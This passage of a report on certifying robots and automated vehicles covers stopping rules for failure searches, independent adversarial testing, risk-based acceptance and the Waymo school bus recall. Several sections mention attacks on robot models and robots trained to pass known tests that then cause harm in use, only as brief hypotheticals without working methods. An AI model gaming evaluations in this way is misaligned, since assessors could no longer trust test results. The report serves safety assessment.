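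*Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) tested a stopping rule on scenes, each defined by three numbers, in which another vehicle cuts in front of an automated car. The rule used two indicators, checked every 250 runs after the first 500, and stopped the search at 2,750 runs. One indicator had passed its threshold of 0.9 several times before then, while a reference score calculated on a grid of scenes was still low, so a developer who relied on that indicator alone would have stopped too early.

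The scenes were simple enough for the researchers to check their rule against a grid. Q-DEG, the search for varied failures described earlier, uses 25 numbers for each scene. A grid with only ten values for each number would contain 10²⁵ scenes, so nobody could check a stopping rule for Q-DEG this way.

### Estimating the chance of a new failure type

Ecologists can estimate how likely they are to come across a new species from the number of species they have seen only once. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies this idea to software testing, with kinds of program behaviour in place of species. If f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about

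f₁/n.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

Suppose a developer runs the same search 200 times, starting from scratch each time, and finds 12 types of failure, five of which appear in only one run each. The chance that the next run finds a new type is then about 5/200, or 2.5 percent.

This is because whichever of the 200 runs came last would have revealed something new only if it contained a type that the other 199 had missed. At most five runs contained such a type, and since the runs are independent and identically distributed, each was equally likely to come last.

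A certifier could tell the developer to keep testing until the estimate falls to 1 percent. If five types had still each appeared only once, that would take 500 runs. The numbers in this example are invented, and no source proposes the 1 percent threshold for certifying a robot or vehicle.

The 2.5 percent is a rough estimate because it depends on only five types. The true chance could easily be 1 percent or 5 percent. It is also a chance per search, not per hour of use. It doesn't indicate how dangerous the next type would be, since the thirteenth could involve a knife even if the 12 known types all involve dropped cups.

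*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) extends the method to tests that have found no errors. The tester also sorts harmless behaviour into types. Any failure would then count as a new type, so the chance of a failure is at most the chance of a new type. With 200 runs and five harmless types each seen once, this upper bound is again about 2.5 percent. The 3/n rule gives 1.5 percent for the same 200 runs and has a stated confidence level, so a certifier would have little reason to prefer the newer method in this case.

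The estimate fails if the search uses earlier runs to choose later ones, and it can then be too high or too low. For example, the program by Hodge and colleagues produces variants of scenes that cause trouble. If it spent 150 of its 200 runs on variants of one collision, every failure type it found might appear more than once. The estimate would then be zero even though large parts of the search space remained untested.

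Q-DEG has the opposite tendency because it reduces the reward for failures it has already found many times. If it found 12 types once each, the estimate would be 12/200, or 6 percent, even if no other types existed. The reasoning about the last run fails for both programs because each run depends on the earlier ones, so the runs could not have taken place in a different order.

The developer can solve this by treating a complete learning search as one run, then clearing its memory and starting again with new random choices. This takes many attempts. One Q-DEG search used 3,200, so 200 searches would need 640,000. At a minute per attempt, a single robot would take more than 14 months, but 100 simulated robots in parallel could finish in less than five days.

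The result also depends on what counts as a separate type of failure. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, removes near-duplicates, turns each remaining failure into a sequence of events, and groups similar sequences. A looser definition of "similar" gives fewer groups. If the developer in the example merged the five rare types with more common ones, the estimate would fall from 2.5 percent to zero without more testing. The search plan should therefore set the grouping rule as well as the stopping rule.

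### Independent searchers

A manufacturer that searches its own product for failures has a reason to stop early. An outside team has less reason to, but may not have enough access to find many. The ANNIE attack on camera images, for example, worked far less often when the attacker had no access to the network's internals. A report that an independent team found nothing is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes the team's access.

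In a white paper, ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore come closest to proposing independent searches. They suggest an arrangement for embodied AI similar to Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies that build generative AI applications work with specialist testers. The sandbox has 13 prequalified testing firms. They do not specify what access the testers of a robot should have.

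A clause could define three levels of access, though no source proposes these particular ones. At the lowest level, the team would have only the finished machine. At the next, it could also run the manufacturer's simulator without limit and see every output. At the highest, it would have the network's weights and could use gradients to find the most harmful changes. The test report would include the level of access, the number of attempts and the failures the team already knew about. An assessor could then treat finding no failures at the highest level as stronger evidence than finding none at the lowest.

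Manufacturers will object most to handing over the weights. The weights are valuable trade secrets, and a thief could use them to design attacks on every robot that runs the same model. The team could work on the manufacturer's computers, but the manufacturer might then see which scenes the team was trying and train the robot on them.

There may also be too few people to carry out the searches. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* estimates that companies developing general-purpose robot models have raised more than $18.7 billion, while dedicated funding for the models' safety "rounds to zero". The institute is seeking donations for such research, so it has an interest in making the gap look large. Even so, requiring an independent search for every robot would probably create a queue.

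Outside searchers are most useful when manufacturers train their robots to pass a known test. The institute worries about robots that do well in evaluations and then cause unexpected harm in use. If manufacturers knew that every certifier used Q-DEG, they would train their robots on scenes from Q-DEG. Such training worked well in the Q-DEG experiments, but a robot's success in those scenes would not show how it handles scenes that a different search would find.

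An independent team can make this harder by keeping some scenes secret and changing its methods between products. Hodge and colleagues suggest switching language models partway through a search, because different models tend to generate different scenes. However, a manufacturer whose robot fails on a secret scene needs enough detail to fix the cause, and the team cannot reuse the scene as a fresh test after sharing that detail.

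### Acceptance by severity and likelihood

Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds. That rate is a poor pass criterion for certification because it doesn't measure how harmful the result is or how often the input will occur in use.

In a hypothetical example, a tester finds elaborate prompts that make one robot drop a sponge in 90 percent of attempts, and certain everyday wordings make another robot swing a knife close to a person in 2 percent of attempts. A 10 percent limit on attack success would reject the first robot and accept the second. If a fleet of the second robot receives 2 million commands a day and 1 in 1,000 uses one of the dangerous wordings, the fleet will swing a knife near someone about 40 times a day.

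Parts of a clause that would replace attack success rates with severity and likelihood exist, but no source proposes a complete one. Functional safety engineers already grade hazards by severity and likelihood. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore call for shared risk classes, so that a buyer can distinguish a robot for an isolated factory cell from one for a public space. The draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification on AI and functional safety, would add statistical performance assessment with explicit confidence levels and representative data, according to Jelizaveta Konstantinova, writing for the IET, a British engineering institution.

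For each failure found, a manufacturer would have to estimate the worst plausible injury and how often the triggering input occurs in use. Importance sampling can help estimate that frequency if the operational profile is known. If somebody has to choose the input deliberately, the manufacturer would rate how easy the attack is instead of guessing a frequency.

This could produce false precision, because a likelihood of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ looks authoritative even if the most important number in the calculation was a guess. The assessor could require a range instead and check whether the decision changes within it, though no source proposes this. In the knife example, suppose the dangerous wordings make up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 commands. The robots would then swing a knife near someone between twice in five days and 40 times a day. Both rates are unacceptable, so the assessor can reject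 the robot without knowing the exact figure. If only one end of the range were acceptable, the manufacturer would have to collect more data or add a safeguard.

### Joint safety and security analysis

In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that separate safety and security assessments overlook risks that arise when software, sensors and motors interact. For instance, a robot's laser scanner can give the same false reading whether an attacker fires a laser pulse at it or light happens to reflect off a surface. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore also want safety and cybersecurity assessed together.

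A joint clause would require the manufacturer to keep one list of found failures, each rated by both the safety team and the security team. An assessor could then look for failures that each team had left to the other, such as a road sign with a patch on it that nobody had compared with a muddy one.

Feng and colleagues' definition of safety is too broad for a certifier to use as it stands. It includes whether people can understand the robot's reasoning and whether its behaviour matches human intentions. A robot that takes an inefficient route to the kitchen might fail to meet this definition without endangering anyone, so the joint list should contain only failures that can cause harm.

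Keeping one list also creates a conflict over secrecy. Safety engineers want assessors, suppliers and other manufacturers to learn from each failure, but security engineers want as few people as possible to have a working attack, such as a prompt that makes a robot push someone. The manufacturer could describe the type of failure in the assurance case and keep the exact prompt in a restricted file, although no source proposes this arrangement. The assessor would still need access to the file to confirm that the repair works.

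### The Waymo school bus recall

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a well-documented failure that appeared after release. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too soon.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With that method, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before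 the update.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is back in |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
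| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the remedy worked |

Waymo's report lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions between 25 September and 14 November 2025. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so it concluded that other similar incidents were likely. At that mileage, 12 citations in seven weeks is about one for every 1.2 million miles. A random 100,000-mile road test would have had roughly an 8 percent chance of including such a case. Citations understate the number of failures, since the first known case did not lead to a citation.

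A search focused on school buses would have had a much better chance of finding the failure. It could vary the length of the stop, the position of the bus and the surrounding traffic, and score each run by how close the car came to moving off while the stop arm was out. The version of adaptive stress testing that compares two releases would suit this task, because the failure occurred only with the new software. Waymo's recall report doesn't describe the tests the company ran before the August release, so it is impossible to tell whether such a search would have added anything.

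The January case had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan about whether a school bus with active signals was present. The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

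Fixing the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented this. The hazard was the same, but it arose because the car acted on a person's wrong answer. A search limited to the faulty software would have missed the case. Testers who started from the hazard could have given the simulated car wrong answers from the assistant and checked whether it still waited.

The case also shows how hard such a failure is to judge by likelihood. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's chief safety officer also said, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. A fleet can have a good overall record and still have one dangerous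 type of failure. A manufacturer should not be able to excuse this failure by pointing out that human drivers do the same, because the harm to a child stepping out from behind a bus could be so severe.

The new inquiry into Waymo covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters report. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had reported that the fix was complete. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo responded that it had received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That suggests improvement, but a period without citations is weaker evidence than a deliberate search that finds no failures.

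### A new search after updates and field failures

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore want standards to cover validation after each update, and Ando asks for safety cases for model updates. Hodge and colleagues plan to retest their robot after retraining, on the scenes where it failed and on newly generated ones. The old scenes would show whether retraining fixed the failures, and the new ones would show whether the robot had learned to handle only the old scenes and whether retraining had caused other failures.

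A clause could require both tests after every update and a search around each serious failure in the field. For Waymo, the search would have started from the case on 22 September. Testers could have recreated it in simulation and varied it until they found the conditions that made a car drive on. This takes much less work than searching the entire operational design domain, because testers can start from a known failure.

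The clause would need to define which updates require a full search. A rule based on the size of the change would be easy to apply, but Waymo's case suggests that it could miss dangerous updates. The August update changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, and cars drove past school buses as a result. A safer rule, which no source proposes in this form, would require repeating the search for every hazard that could kill someone, whatever part of the software had changed, and allow a smaller set of tests for other hazards.

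Repeated searches delay repairs. Waymo began installing its fix six days after deciding to issue it. If a compulsory search had added four weeks, the cars would have received about seven more citations at the earlier rate. Developers should therefore be allowed to release an urgent fix after a short search and complete the full one afterwards.

The developer can also restrict the machine while the search continues. Waymo did this after two other kinds of failure appeared in use. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that its cars might slow for a flooded lane on faster roads but fail to stop. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. According to a separate NHTSA recall notice, Waymo also restricted freeway driving after its cars were found to be at risk of entering closed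 construction zones there.

The Austin school district wanted a similar restriction for school buses, and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. The car in the January incident was driving without a passenger or driver shortly before 8 a.m., while a bus was collecting students. Such a restriction means the company makes fewer journeys, but it protects children even if engineers have misunderstood the cause of the failure.

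Repeated searching is hardest to apply to a robot that keeps learning in use. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that the safety of such a machine could change daily, and no manufacturer could complete a full search every day. The practical options are to freeze the network between approved updates or let it learn only within limits enforced by a separately certified guard. Freezing the network ensures that the search results apply to the network the robot is running. If the robot keeps learning within a guard's limits, the assessor also needs evidence that nothing it learns can weaken the guard or create a hazard the guard doesn't cover.
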